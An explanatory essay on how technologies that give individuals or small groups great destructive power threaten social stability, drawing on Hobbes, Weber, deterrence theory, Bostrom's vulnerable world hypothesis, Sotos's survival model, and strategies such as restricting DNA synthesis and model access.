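# Why technologies that grant great power can destabilise a society, and how stability might be preserved when many people hold them

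## How social order depends on who can do harm

In most modern states, almost anyone can injure or kill another person, very few people can kill thousands, and the government commands more force than any group likely to oppose it. Technology can change each of these facts. A cheap new weapon might let ordinary people kill thousands, and an expensive one might let its few owners rule everybody else. Philosophers, lawyers and security scholars debate whether a society could stay stable after such a change, and what its members would have to give up to keep it that way.

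Stability here means a social order's capacity to keep working and to change peacefully, without collapse or seizure by force. A country whose voters regularly throw out the government can be very stable, while a calm dictatorship may be unstable because a coup may be the only way to change its ruler.

### Hobbes on equality and the sovereign

In *Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument that order needs a single overwhelming power. He began by claiming that nobody is strong enough to be safe alone. People differ in strength, but even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger.

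Hobbes's argument then rests mostly on fear. People of roughly equal ability have roughly equal hope of getting what they want, and when two of them want something they can't share, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a good house must expect others to band together and take it, and the new owners will then face the same danger. It is therefore reasonable to strike first and to keep subduing possible attackers until none poses a threat. Even people who would happily live within modest limits can't safely do so, because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest for its own sake and a person who only defends will eventually lose. Greed and wounded pride also cause quarrels, but distrust alone would be enough to start the fighting.

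Hobbes called this condition war, by which he meant any period when everyone knows that others are ready to fight, even if no one is fighting. He compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. People farm, build and trade little during such a period, because they cannot count on keeping the proceeds. He reminded readers who found this too bleak that they locked their doors at night, and their chests even against their own servants and children, in a country that already had laws and armed officers. He conceded that the whole world had probably never lived this way at once.

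Hobbes argued that people cannot secure peace just by agreeing to stop fighting, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words." Nor did he think a small alliance gives much security, since a few extra men on the other side are enough to give it the advantage and invite an attack. A large crowd does no better if each member follows his own judgement, because they get in each other's way. A common commander for one war helps until the war ends, when the members' interests diverge again. Hobbes concluded that everyone must hand over their power to one man or one assembly, each on condition that the others do the same. The sovereign then has so much strength that fear of it keeps the peace.

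Under Hobbes's solution, subjects can still murder one another after they make their covenant. The sovereign keeps order because no subject or small group of subjects can match its power, and because nearly every subject fears death. It is hard to see how the covenant would hold if one person could do as much damage as an army. Hobbes also noticed that sovereigns have no sovereign above them, so they are always armed against each other like gladiators. He thought this tolerable because their subjects could still work in peace, but that judgement is harder to make now that nuclear weapons exist.

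### Weber on the monopoly of force

In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state by its means because he thought no list of aims could define it. A state, he said, is a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Everyone else may use force only as far as the state permits.

When a state successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate violence, people generally accept its rulings about who may use force and when. The state permits a security guard or a person fighting off an attacker to use force. Every state still has muggers, who use force without permission, so no state has a monopoly of violence itself. Weber added that force is neither the normal nor the only tool of government. People also obey out of tradition, devotion to a particular leader, or belief in the validity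 of the law. His account therefore gives terror a smaller role than Hobbes's, in which it is the main reason people obey.

Weber also argued that rulers need physical control of the goods that violence requires, as well as a staff who will obey them. In his account, modern states developed as monarchs took the means of warfare and administration from the people who had owned them privately. A ruler who equipped his soldiers from his own armouries depended much less on independent nobles. States therefore had to build their monopoly on violence, and they could do so partly because weapons could be collected and guarded. A weapon that anyone could make at home from common materials would be much harder to take away.

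### Why punishing afterwards usually works

Neither Hobbes's sovereign nor Weber's state has to stop every crime to keep order, and real states don't come close to doing so. In the United States in 2025, police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes, according to WYDaily (2026). A crime is cleared when police make an arrest or close the case by exceptional means, for example because the suspect has died. Society still remained stable, and the murder rate of 4.1 per 100,000 people equalled the lowest since national estimates began in 1936, according to Axios' *FBI* (2026). In a country of about 340 million, that rate still means roughly 14,000 killings. Property crime fell by an estimated 12.4% even though most of it went unsolved, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026).

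A society can live with this because each act does limited damage. In *Our Security Models Will Never Work*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013) wrote that traditional security works mainly after the fact, with governments mostly leaving dangerous objects alone and punishing the people who misuse them. In his example, letting people own baseball bats and arresting those who use them in a riot is sensible only if society can tolerate the occasional riot. Where it can't tolerate the result, governments act beforehand by watching people or banning things. Schneier noted that they already do this with explosives, biological agents and some classes of munitions.

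The legal economist Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, worked out when it makes sense for the state to step in before an act, after the act whether or not it did any harm, or only once harm has occurred. Prevention is sometimes cheaper, as when a fence around a reservoir costs less than stationing police there to catch polluters. More often it is far more expensive. The state could prevent bad driving by seating an officer beside every driver, but fines prevent most of it at a tiny fraction of the cost. Lack of information is another reason to wait. The state seldom knows which of the people carrying guns will threaten someone, so it may do better to punish those who brandish a gun than to stop everyone from carrying one.

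All of this leans on deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a cost that the actor wants to avoid. In the simplest version, a threat works when

*p* × *s* > *b*

where *p* is the chance that the offender suffers the sanction, *s* is the size of the sanction and *b* is what the offender gains from the act. Shavell gave a small example. Suppose an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would be better off without the act. If the state fines people only when the harm occurs, the fine has to reach 500 before it deters (10% of 500 is 50), and a person with less than 500 to lose can ignore it. If the state reliably fines the act itself, anyone with at least 50 to lose will hold back. Moving the penalty earlier makes a modest threat go further, provided the state can detect the act.

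Greater harm doesn't by itself make an offender harder to deter, since *b* may be no larger for a massacre than for a robbery. But it does make each failure of deterrence more damaging, and deterrence will always fail sometimes, because a few offenders expect to escape and a few don't mind dying. Such a person with a knife may kill several people before the police stop him, but society carries on. If he had the means to kill everyone in a city, no later punishment would repair much. A failure rate that is acceptable for burglary could therefore destroy a society when offenders have weapons this powerful.

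### Two ways to upset the arrangement

A technology can break this arrangement by letting many people do great harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of do-it-yourself biology tools that would make it easy for anyone with basic training to kill millions. The government may be as strong as ever in this scenario, but it can't watch everyone, and missing even one or a few attacks could be catastrophic. Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization nearly certain unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

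A technology can also let a few people dominate everyone else. Bostrom's historical example is the European inventions that made ocean crossings and distant conquest possible, with disastrous results for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, though imported disease also killed enormous numbers. Something similar could happen inside a single country. The rulers Weber described needed soldiers and officials who would obey, which gave many people some power to refuse. A weapon that a few loyal operators can run would take much of that power away.

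One invention can create both dangers. Schneier, in *The Quick vs. the Strong* (2017), argued that the internet helped hackers, dissidents and criminals first, because they adopt new tools quickly. Governments and large companies were slower, but they had more power for the internet to magnify, and they used it for surveillance, censorship and propaganda. He thought the trend at the time favoured the strong, and expected it to reverse eventually. If he is right, whether a technology empowers the many or the few can change over time, and a policy made for one phase may suit the next one badly.

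The obvious protection against millions of people with terrible weapons is a strong authority that controls the weapons and watches the people. But such an authority is well placed to dominate them, and the obvious way to prevent that, spreading power more widely, increases the number of people who could misuse it. Most of the disagreement about policy comes from how people weigh the danger of misuse against the danger of domination.

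The severity of either danger depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack, relative to protecting against attack, with a given set of technologies. If nearly everyone owned a certain weapon but a cheap shield stopped it, its spread would hardly matter. The balance can also change. In *How Changing Technology Affects Security*, Schneier (2012) pointed out that attackers and defenders both benefit from new inventions but adopt them differently, because a society has to adopt a security measure as a group, which requires agreement and paperwork.

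### Closed and open technologies

Whether a dangerous capability proliferates, meaning that it spreads from a few holders to many, depends a good deal on how people develop and sell it. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin (2020) distinguished two settings in which proliferation happens very differently.

In a closed technological revolution, states control the important inventions. Nuclear weapons, radar, battleships and jet fighters were expensive, rare and hard to build, and usually needed long government programmes and specialised experts. Officials could restrict them through secrecy and security clearances, and track who else was acquiring them. In an open revolution, commerce drives development and the public can buy the results. Companies want the largest possible market, so they design products that people can easily use and experiment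 with, even without understanding how they work. Tinkerers combine these products in ways the inventors never planned. Cronin's present-day examples include drones, gene-editing tools, machine learning and firearms that hobbyists print from online files. She also classed the era of dynamite as open, and argued that strategists trained on nuclear weapons should study the late nineteenth century instead.

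Cronin reserved the word "proliferation" for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and said that open technologies "diffuse", as the telegraph and the car did. The broader sense of proliferation covers both. The term "dual-use" describes technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, though defence experts have generally used it for technologies with parallel military and civilian applications. Cronin preferred "multiuse" for open technologies, because professionals, hobbyists and ordinary consumers all keep finding new uses for them. Under either name, a ban on the harmful use tends to block the beneficial one too.

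A technology can also move from one category to the other. The US government paid for the Global Positioning System and the research network that became the internet, and from 1993 it deliberately opened maturing information technologies to commercial development. The categories also combine several things that can vary independently, including who pays for the research, how much a finished product costs and how much skill it takes to use. Satellite navigation still depends on costly state-run satellites, although anyone with a phone can use it. So it is probably better to ask which part of a technology is scarce and who controls it than to label the whole technology open or closed.

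Cronin's main worry is violence from below, by terrorists and other private groups. Deborah Avant, reviewing Cronin's book *Power to the People* in Law, Avant and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-14* (2021), objected that it assumed state power would usually manage violence well, when new technology also helps malevolent states. Avant added that the features that attract terrorists to a tool, such as low cost and ease of use, are also much of what makes it useful to everyone else, so clumsy regulation could do serious damage. Cronin replied that the book describes plenty of abuses by governments, but that its subject was private violence. She also argued that democracies need a middle way between repression and indifference, which few people would dispute, though it is hard to say where it lies.

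Proposals for preserving stability draw on four strategies. The first is to restrict access to the most dangerous materials, knowledge or machines to a few people. The second is to distribute capabilities widely enough that no holder can dominate the rest. The third is to build defences that make attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive, so that less depends on who has the weapon. The fourth is surveillance close enough to allow preventive policing, in which the authorities detect and stop illegal acts before they happen.

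## The argument that widely held destructive power leads to collapse

In 2019, Bostrom made the best-known argument that widely held destructive power would end in collapse. He compared invention to drawing balls from a huge urn without being able to put any back, because people can't un-invent a technology. A white ball is a beneficial technology, a grey one does moderate harm or has mixed effects, and a black one destroys, by default, the civilisation that invents it. His definition of "technology" included ideologies and ways of organising people as well as machines. Humanity has drawn many balls without finding a black one, which Bostrom attributed to luck rather than careful policy.

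A long record of safe inventions can be strong evidence that the next one will be safe, but weak evidence that all the later ones will be. Suppose people have drawn *n* safe balls from the urn and know nothing else about it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating probabilities in such cases, puts the chance that the next ball is black at 1/(*n* + 2), which is tiny when *n* is large. But it puts the chance of at least one black ball in the next *n* draws at about one half. Real inventions aren't random draws, so these figures only illustrate the point and shouldn't be taken literally.

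### Easy nukes

To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom asked what would have happened if people could have made a nuclear bomb with a battery, a metal object and some glass. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make.

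In this alternative history, Szilard tries secrecy first. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he explains why, and each explanation spreads the secret. The government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder what was so dangerous, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would also discover it independently. The authorities could try to confiscate the ingredients, and might collect most of the batteries and window panes, but a civilization can hardly give up metal, and broken glass would lie around for a long time.

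In Bostrom's scenario, extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities. In the version he called optimistic, the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the police may immediately execute anyone they find with banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody left can assemble a bomb. Even then, people would remember how the bomb worked, and the danger would return once they relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

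A battery and some glass can't set off a nuclear explosion, but the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) argued in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the true story would have sounded almost as absurd beforehand. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew a great deal about explosives, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. The energy is also inexpensive. Nielsen calculated that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000 as wholesale electricity, and that a large American thermonuclear bomb costs only about $8,000 per kiloton. Nuclear weapons are hard to make because the material is scarce and the engineering is difficult, and no general law guarantees that the next weapon will have similar obstacles.

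Nielsen thought the absence of accidental catastrophes was some evidence that no very easy catastrophe is possible, but that this reasoning fails once people understand what they are looking for. Random events produce only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the physics can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there. Yet once its inhabitants knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, any of them might be able to set the whole surface alight, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen had made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the planet illustrates how ignorance can protect people, but we can't infer from it whether Earth has anything comparable.

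### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if people keep developing technology, they will eventually acquire a set of capabilities that makes devastation extremely likely, unless civilization "sufficiently exits" what he called the semi-anarchic default condition. Because the hypothesis concerns the whole set of capabilities, a new weapon can create a vulnerability that the invention of an affordable shield later removes.

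Bostrom defined devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, and more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. World output fell by perhaps 15% in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set this threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thought even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could stop the occasional destruction of whole regions.

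The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop an individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. Countries have no dependable way to solve shared problems when vital security interests are at stake.
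- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to what Bostrom called the apocalyptic residual, meaning actors who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

This describes the present world fairly well. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, and no government stands above them. The phrase "sufficiently exits" is rather vague, though. Bostrom said that how far civilization would have to change depends on the particular vulnerability, which is reasonable but makes the hypothesis harder to define precisely. He regarded its truth as an open question and thought only that nobody could reasonably be confident it was false.

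### When too many people can do too much harm

The easy nukes story describes what Bostrom called a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual will very probably use it to devastate civilization. A technology that is harder to use can still create this vulnerability if it is more destructive, and vice versa. If anyone could make a thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would certainly be vulnerable. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. But if the same five people could use that year to make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom expected civilization to last only a few years.

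If people could build city-destroying bombs at home, civilization would be in danger even without a conspiracy. One person would find it very hard to carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught, but hundreds of people might each destroy one city for their own reasons, such as revenge, ideology, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom argued that if a randomly chosen person has even a small chance of wanting to do this, a large enough population will almost certainly contain many who do. He added that the first attack would put the idea in everyone's mind.

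Deterrence stops most people but fails against those who value mass destruction more than their own lives. In the inequality *p* × *s* > *b*, raising the chance of punishment *p* to certainty helps only if the punishment *s* outweighs the offender's gain *b*. A state can do little worse to a murderer than kill him, which these people would accept. Bostrom concluded that, for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police caught every attacker. He thought it plausible, though this is a guess, that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.

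Bostrom thought that shrinking the apocalyptic residual, through better mental health care or less extremism, would help surprisingly little. Halving it might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how powerful the technology would be. He suggested treating it as roughly equally likely that an average person could kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Killing 1.2 billion people would take about 1,200 successful attackers if each could kill one million, but only one if that person could kill everyone.

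Bostrom didn't show the calculation, but one can reconstruct it. Let *n* be the number of people who are willing and able to attack, and *k* the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization. Devastation follows if *n* is at least *k*, so halving *n* prevents this only when *k* lies between *n*/2 and *n*. Suppose *k* is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and so on. If *n* is 1,000, three of these ranges lie below it. On a logarithmic scale, 500 to 1,000 covers about 0.3 of one range, so halving *n* cuts the risk by 0.3/3, or 10%. If *n* is a million, six ranges lie below it and the cut is 5%.

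By the same arithmetic, reducing the number of attackers lowers the risk much more when the group is small. With only ten willing and able attackers, halving their number cuts the risk by 30%, and with only one, removing that person eliminates it. Bostrom's pessimism about changing people's motives therefore depends on there being many willing attackers with access to the weapon. He accepted that better screening of laboratory staff might make a real difference in the early years of a technology, when only a few specialists could use it.

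### Vulnerabilities that don't require mass access

Bostrom also described dangers that could arise even if ordinary people never obtained terrible weapons. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do so. In his example, "safe first strike", he imagines a Cold War in which nuclear submarines are easy to find. In the actual Cold War, each superpower could expect some of its submarines to survive a surprise attack and retaliate. If neither could expect this, and missile launches were too hard to detect in time, the side that fired first might wipe out the other and suffer fairly little damage. Both governments might then attack out of fear, as Hobbes expected neighbours to do when they had no common ruler.

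In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each profit from doing something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. Bostrom imagined a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that ordinary fuel use warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C. He guessed that a saving of less than 1% of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into the harmful act. In a Type-0 vulnerability, people use a technology in good faith and it turns out to carry a hidden risk. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom observed that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

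These dangers call for different remedies. Bostrom saw no general solution to Type-1 risks except extremely effective preventive policing, of which his High-tech Panopticon is the extreme case. Stronger policing within each country would not stop governments from attacking each other, and he thought preventing such attacks would require effective global governance. Protecting against a pathogen that could kill billions would require both, since any country that declined to police its citizens would endanger all the others.

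### Sotos's model of survival

Bostrom's argument says little about how soon a disaster might come. The physician John Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a simple model that puts a time on it. Suppose *E* people can each end civilization and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any given year. The chance that one of them refrains for a year is 1 − *P*. If they act independently, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *P*) multiplied by itself *E* times, and over *y* years civilization survives with probability

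(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

Setting this to one half and solving for *y* gives the median survival time, which for small *P* is about

0.7 / (*EP*)

so doubling the number of holders halves the time, as does doubling the chance that each of them acts.

As a proxy for *E*, Sotos used the number of people with papers on genetic techniques in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, which was about 180,000. Nobody can measure *P*, so it makes sense to try several values.

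| Chance that a given holder acts in a year | Chance of disaster in a year | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 16% | about 4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.8% | about 39 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.18% | about 390 years |

In the last row, the 180,000 people are assumed to be so peaceful that, on average, only one of them would attack about every 550 years. Civilization would still probably fall within four centuries.

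Sotos also offered this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations if intelligent life is common. Half the remaining civilizations disappear each time the median survival time passes, so after 80 such periods only about one in 10^24 is left. With a median of 390 years, that would take about 31,000 years, which is very short in the history of a galaxy. This explanation works only if nearly every civilization develops advanced biotechnology before it spreads to other stars, and if none finds a lasting way to reduce the risk.

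The mathematician Joshua Cooper had already proposed a similar answer in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argued that any species with computers good enough for building rockets would soon use them to decipher its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual would then design a pathogen to kill everyone. His model gave a mean lifetime of 8,000 years, which corresponds to a median of about 5,500 if the annual risk is constant. Sotos's 180,000 holders would produce the same result if each had about a one in 1.4 billion chance of acting each year.

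The results therefore range from four years to several thousand, depending on a number that nobody knows, so we can't use the models to predict when civilization will end. They are more useful for showing how small *P* has to be when *E* is large, though that conclusion depends on several assumptions.

### Testing the assumptions

The models treat holders as independent, but people tend to become violent in the same places and periods because of wars, ideologies and imitation. If the average risk stays the same, this clustering lengthens survival. In the four-year case, if each year has a one in ten chance of carrying ten times the average risk and all other years are safe, median survival rises to about eight years. This is because many would-be attackers act in the same bad year, when one attack is enough to end the world. However, imitation could also raise the average risk, which would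 shorten survival. If an attack needs several willing specialists who trust each other, the number of people with the right skills is a poor guide to the risk, because most of the dangerous ones may never find a partner.

More seriously, the calculation treats every attempt as a success. If only one attempt in a hundred works, the effective *P* falls a hundredfold and the median rises from four years to 390. Publishing a paper on a genetic technique is also very different from being able to build and release a pathogen that ends civilization. If only 1% of the authors could do it, the median would again be a hundred times longer, or about 39,000 years with both corrections. People who have never published might have the skills too, so the count could be too low, but probably not by nearly as much.

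If those 180,000 authors had all been able to end civilization from 2019 onward, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, the world would have had only about a 28% chance of reaching 2026. Its survival is weak evidence against the most alarming row of the table, or more likely against the assumption that every author already had such power. It is almost no evidence for or against the bottom row, which implies a 99% chance of surviving this long.

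The assumption that *E* and *P* stay constant may matter most. In the 390-year case, if the number of capable people doubles every ten years, the median time to disaster drops to about 48 years. If the yearly risk instead halves every 20 years, the total risk over all future time stays small, and civilization has roughly a 95% chance of never suffering the disaster. Collapse is eventually certain only if the risk doesn't shrink in this way, and the arithmetic can't establish that it won't.

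Sotos's formula accounts for defences through *E*, which is properly the number of people who could end civilization despite whatever protection exists. A vaccine that stopped a whole family of viruses might remove thousands of people from *E* without changing anyone's skills or intentions. But a count of published authors wouldn't fall in response to such a vaccine, so Sotos's figure is a poor guide to a world with improving defences.

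The formula also makes changing people's motives look more promising than Bostrom's 5% or 10% does. Sotos assumed that one attacker is enough, so halving the number of people willing to act doubles the median survival time. Bostrom was mostly asking whether the technology would eventually cause devastation, so a delay hardly mattered to his question. But a delay may decide the outcome if people can use the extra years to build defences, and Bostrom himself thought buying a little time could be worthwhile.

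### Hanson's doubts

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) accepted that Bostrom had raised a fair possibility but doubted that the world was moving towards it. Many people in the technology industry were warning that guns, bombs, germs, aircraft and hacking were letting small groups do more and more damage, but Hanson had seen no data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person acting alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had plotted an index of weapons' theoretical killing power. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon had about the same killing power per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg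 found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

The lack of a trend is a good objection to anyone who claims that individuals are steadily becoming more destructive. It is weaker against Bostrom, who didn't claim this and whose argument needs only one exceptional invention. A chart of the killing power of explosives drawn in 1935 would not have shown that the atomic bomb was coming. Cost per death may also be the wrong measure. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that a thief doesn't pay for the weapon he steals, and that a contagious pathogen costs the same to release whether it kills ten people or ten million. Still, the lack of a trend should lower our estimate of how close the danger is. If individuals had become ten times deadlier every century, there would be data to support Bostrom's scenario as a forecast. At present it is mainly an argument about what might be possible.

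Hanson also suspected that policy built around unlikely extremes would go wrong, much as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". People can imagine disasters that call for more government and disasters caused by too much of it, and he doubted that anyone could weigh one against the other. He thought Bostrom had passed too quickly over the drawbacks of stronger governance, since a search for overlooked dangers should include those too. Hanson preferred to improve the quality of governance, so that societies could gain its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

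Bostrom had said that he was leaving out the drawbacks because they were already well known, and that a full judgement would have to include them. He considered the case for surveillance and global governance only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. That reply is coherent, but it depends on a probability that, Hanson complained, nobody has a good way to find. Bostrom's best answer is probably that waiting for clear evidence is also risky, because international agreements can take decades and a surveillance system many years, while a dangerous result could go from a scientific journal to a popular blog in a week.

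### The friendly world alternative

The opposing view, which Nielsen named the friendly world hypothesis, is that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its extinction almost inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. He wanted a position that was interesting in its own right, with a continuum of views between it and Bostrom's hypothesis, so he chose not to define it as simply the denial of Bostrom's.

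The two hypotheses don't quite exclude each other, partly because they use different thresholds. Bostrom's concerns the death of 15% of humanity, and Nielsen's concerns the end of civilization. If some future technology were almost certain to kill two billion people but could never kill the rest, both hypotheses could be true. Both could also be false, for example if the chance of ever finding a black ball were about 50%. There is a lot of room for a world that is neither doomed nor safe, though much of the public argument treats those as the only two possibilities.

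Nielsen thought the underlying disagreement was about whether "recipes for ruin" are possible, meaning simple, cheap and immensely destructive procedures that are almost impossible to control. For most of his life he had implicitly assumed they weren't, but he came to doubt this because fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons were all hard to foresee before people knew about them. He complained that many enthusiasts for technology treat it as obvious that no such recipes are possible, without giving a reason. He also suggested that people's intuitions follow their training. Physicists have often seen simple rules produce shocking results, while economists mostly haven't, which may explain why they disagree but doesn't show who is right.

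Experiments can't settle the matter either. Building a recipe for ruin would refute the friendly world hypothesis, but it could cause a catastrophe, and Nielsen noted that even this wouldn't prove that disaster had been near-inevitable. Failing to find one wouldn't show that no undiscovered technology could be one. Nielsen thought people could still judge how plausible the hypothesis is from what they know of nature. That seems right, though reasonable people could still disagree widely.

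He also argued that whether a technology is ruinous depends on its surroundings as well as on the laws of physics. A new virus may start a pandemic in one population and die out in another whose immune systems can cope with it, and fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. This weakens the urn picture itself, because on this view a ball has no fixed colour before somebody draws it, and a society can partly decide the colour by what it builds beforehand. Bostrom can accept this, since he allowed for vulnerabilities that close when protective technology arrives. His hypothesis then becomes a prediction that for at least one technology the protection will come too late or never.

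The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objected that Bostrom's urn also makes invention look random. Engineers develop technologies step by step from existing ones, so he proposed mapping the possible branches in advance to find the black balls and avoid drawing them. Bostrom had already conceded part of this when he suggested that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that society should speed up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones. Such a map would also be hazardous, because a list of the most destructive undiscovered technologies would be very useful to people who want to cause harm.

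Ćirković also argued that repression can add people to the apocalyptic residual. He warned of a vicious circle in which surveillance radicalises people, which then seems to justify more surveillance. His main example is fictional, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution, so the mechanism is plausible but he hasn't shown how common it is. Bostrom could reply that, by his own arithmetic, halving a large residual barely lowers the risk, so doubling it would barely raise the risk, and a system that stopped nearly every attack would still be worth having. That reply fails if the residual is small, because a few new members could then raise the risk significantly.

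## The case for restriction

In Sotos's model, cutting the number of weapon holders by a factor of 100 makes civilization last about 100 times longer. In his most alarming case, going from 180,000 holders to 1,800 would raise the median survival time from about four years to about 390. A small group is also easier to vet. If background checks and supervision made each remaining holder ten times less likely to attack, the median would rise to about 3,900 years.

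Restriction also works on people whom nothing deters, because it keeps the weapon out of their reach without the authorities needing to know who they are. It can be better for liberty too. If only a few laboratories can make a deadly pathogen, the state can watch them closely and leave everybody else alone, but if anyone might be able to make one, the police have a reason to watch everyone. A government can also relax rules that turn out to be too tight, whereas nobody can recall a weapon design from the internet.

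All of this assumes that the restriction holds. Suppose officials try to limit the capability to 1,800 holders, but one in ten of the people they exclude gets it anyway. The number of holders then falls only to about 20,000, and the median rises from four years to about 35 instead of 390. Supporters of restriction therefore have to find something that attackers need and can't easily get elsewhere.

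### Where to put the bottleneck

An attacker usually needs knowledge, materials, equipment and some skill, and lacking any one of them may stop him. So a government doesn't have to control everything if it controls one necessary thing well.

Research is the earliest stage at which a dangerous technology can be restricted. Bostrom thought it unrealistic to stop technological development in general, and he thought permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favoured relinquishment, or deliberately giving up a line of work, in a few especially dangerous areas, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium. Any method that produces bomb material with less energy or in a smaller plant makes nuclear weapons easier to build, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that. Relinquishment is most practical when the research needs expensive facilities or public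 money and few people would miss the results. It is much harder to defend when the research also leads to new medicines.

Restricting publication takes few resources, but it mostly just delays the spread of a discovery, because other scientists can make the same one. Bostrom called censorship "at best a stopgap measure". The United States classifies sensitive nuclear research, but doing the same in other fields could mean stopping authors before they publish, which the First Amendment makes difficult.

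Materials make a good bottleneck when they are scarce, hard to produce, easy to detect and not much in demand for other purposes. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium meet most of these conditions, which is one reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. The batteries and glass in the easy nukes story meet none of them. Equipment is worth controlling when only a few firms can make it and buyers can't easily copy it.

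Bostrom's example of controlling equipment is the DNA synthesis machine, which builds genetic material to a chosen sequence. He suggested that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anybody being able to buy a machine. Because such a company sees every order, it can refuse a sequence from a dangerous virus, ask an unfamiliar customer what the DNA is for, and start screening for a new threat as soon as scientists identify it. A manufacturer that sells the machines can usually ask questions only at the sale. Most biologists would still get their DNA, though they might wait longer and would have to reveal what they were working on. The arrangement fails if people can build good machines themselves, or if one provider anywhere in the world doesn't check its orders.

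AI companies face a similar choice about their finished products. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests, block some of them and close accounts. If it publishes the model for download, users can remove the safeguards and the company can't take the model back. For that reason, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell) recommends that developers of high-risk systems sometimes offer controlled access instead of an open release.

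Governments can also restrict who may use a product. Bostrom suggested licensing do-it-yourself biologists and screening laboratory staff. Such restrictions work best when few people have a legitimate need for the product and the capability is hard to pass on. For example, it is fairly easy to enforce a licence for handling a bulky, guarded machine, but much harder to enforce one for reading a file.

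### Buying time for defences

A restriction that eventually fails can still be useful. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He pointed out that this makes sense even if every possible technology will be invented sooner or later, because the order matters. Ideally the protection arrives before the weapon, but if it arrives after, a shorter gap is better.

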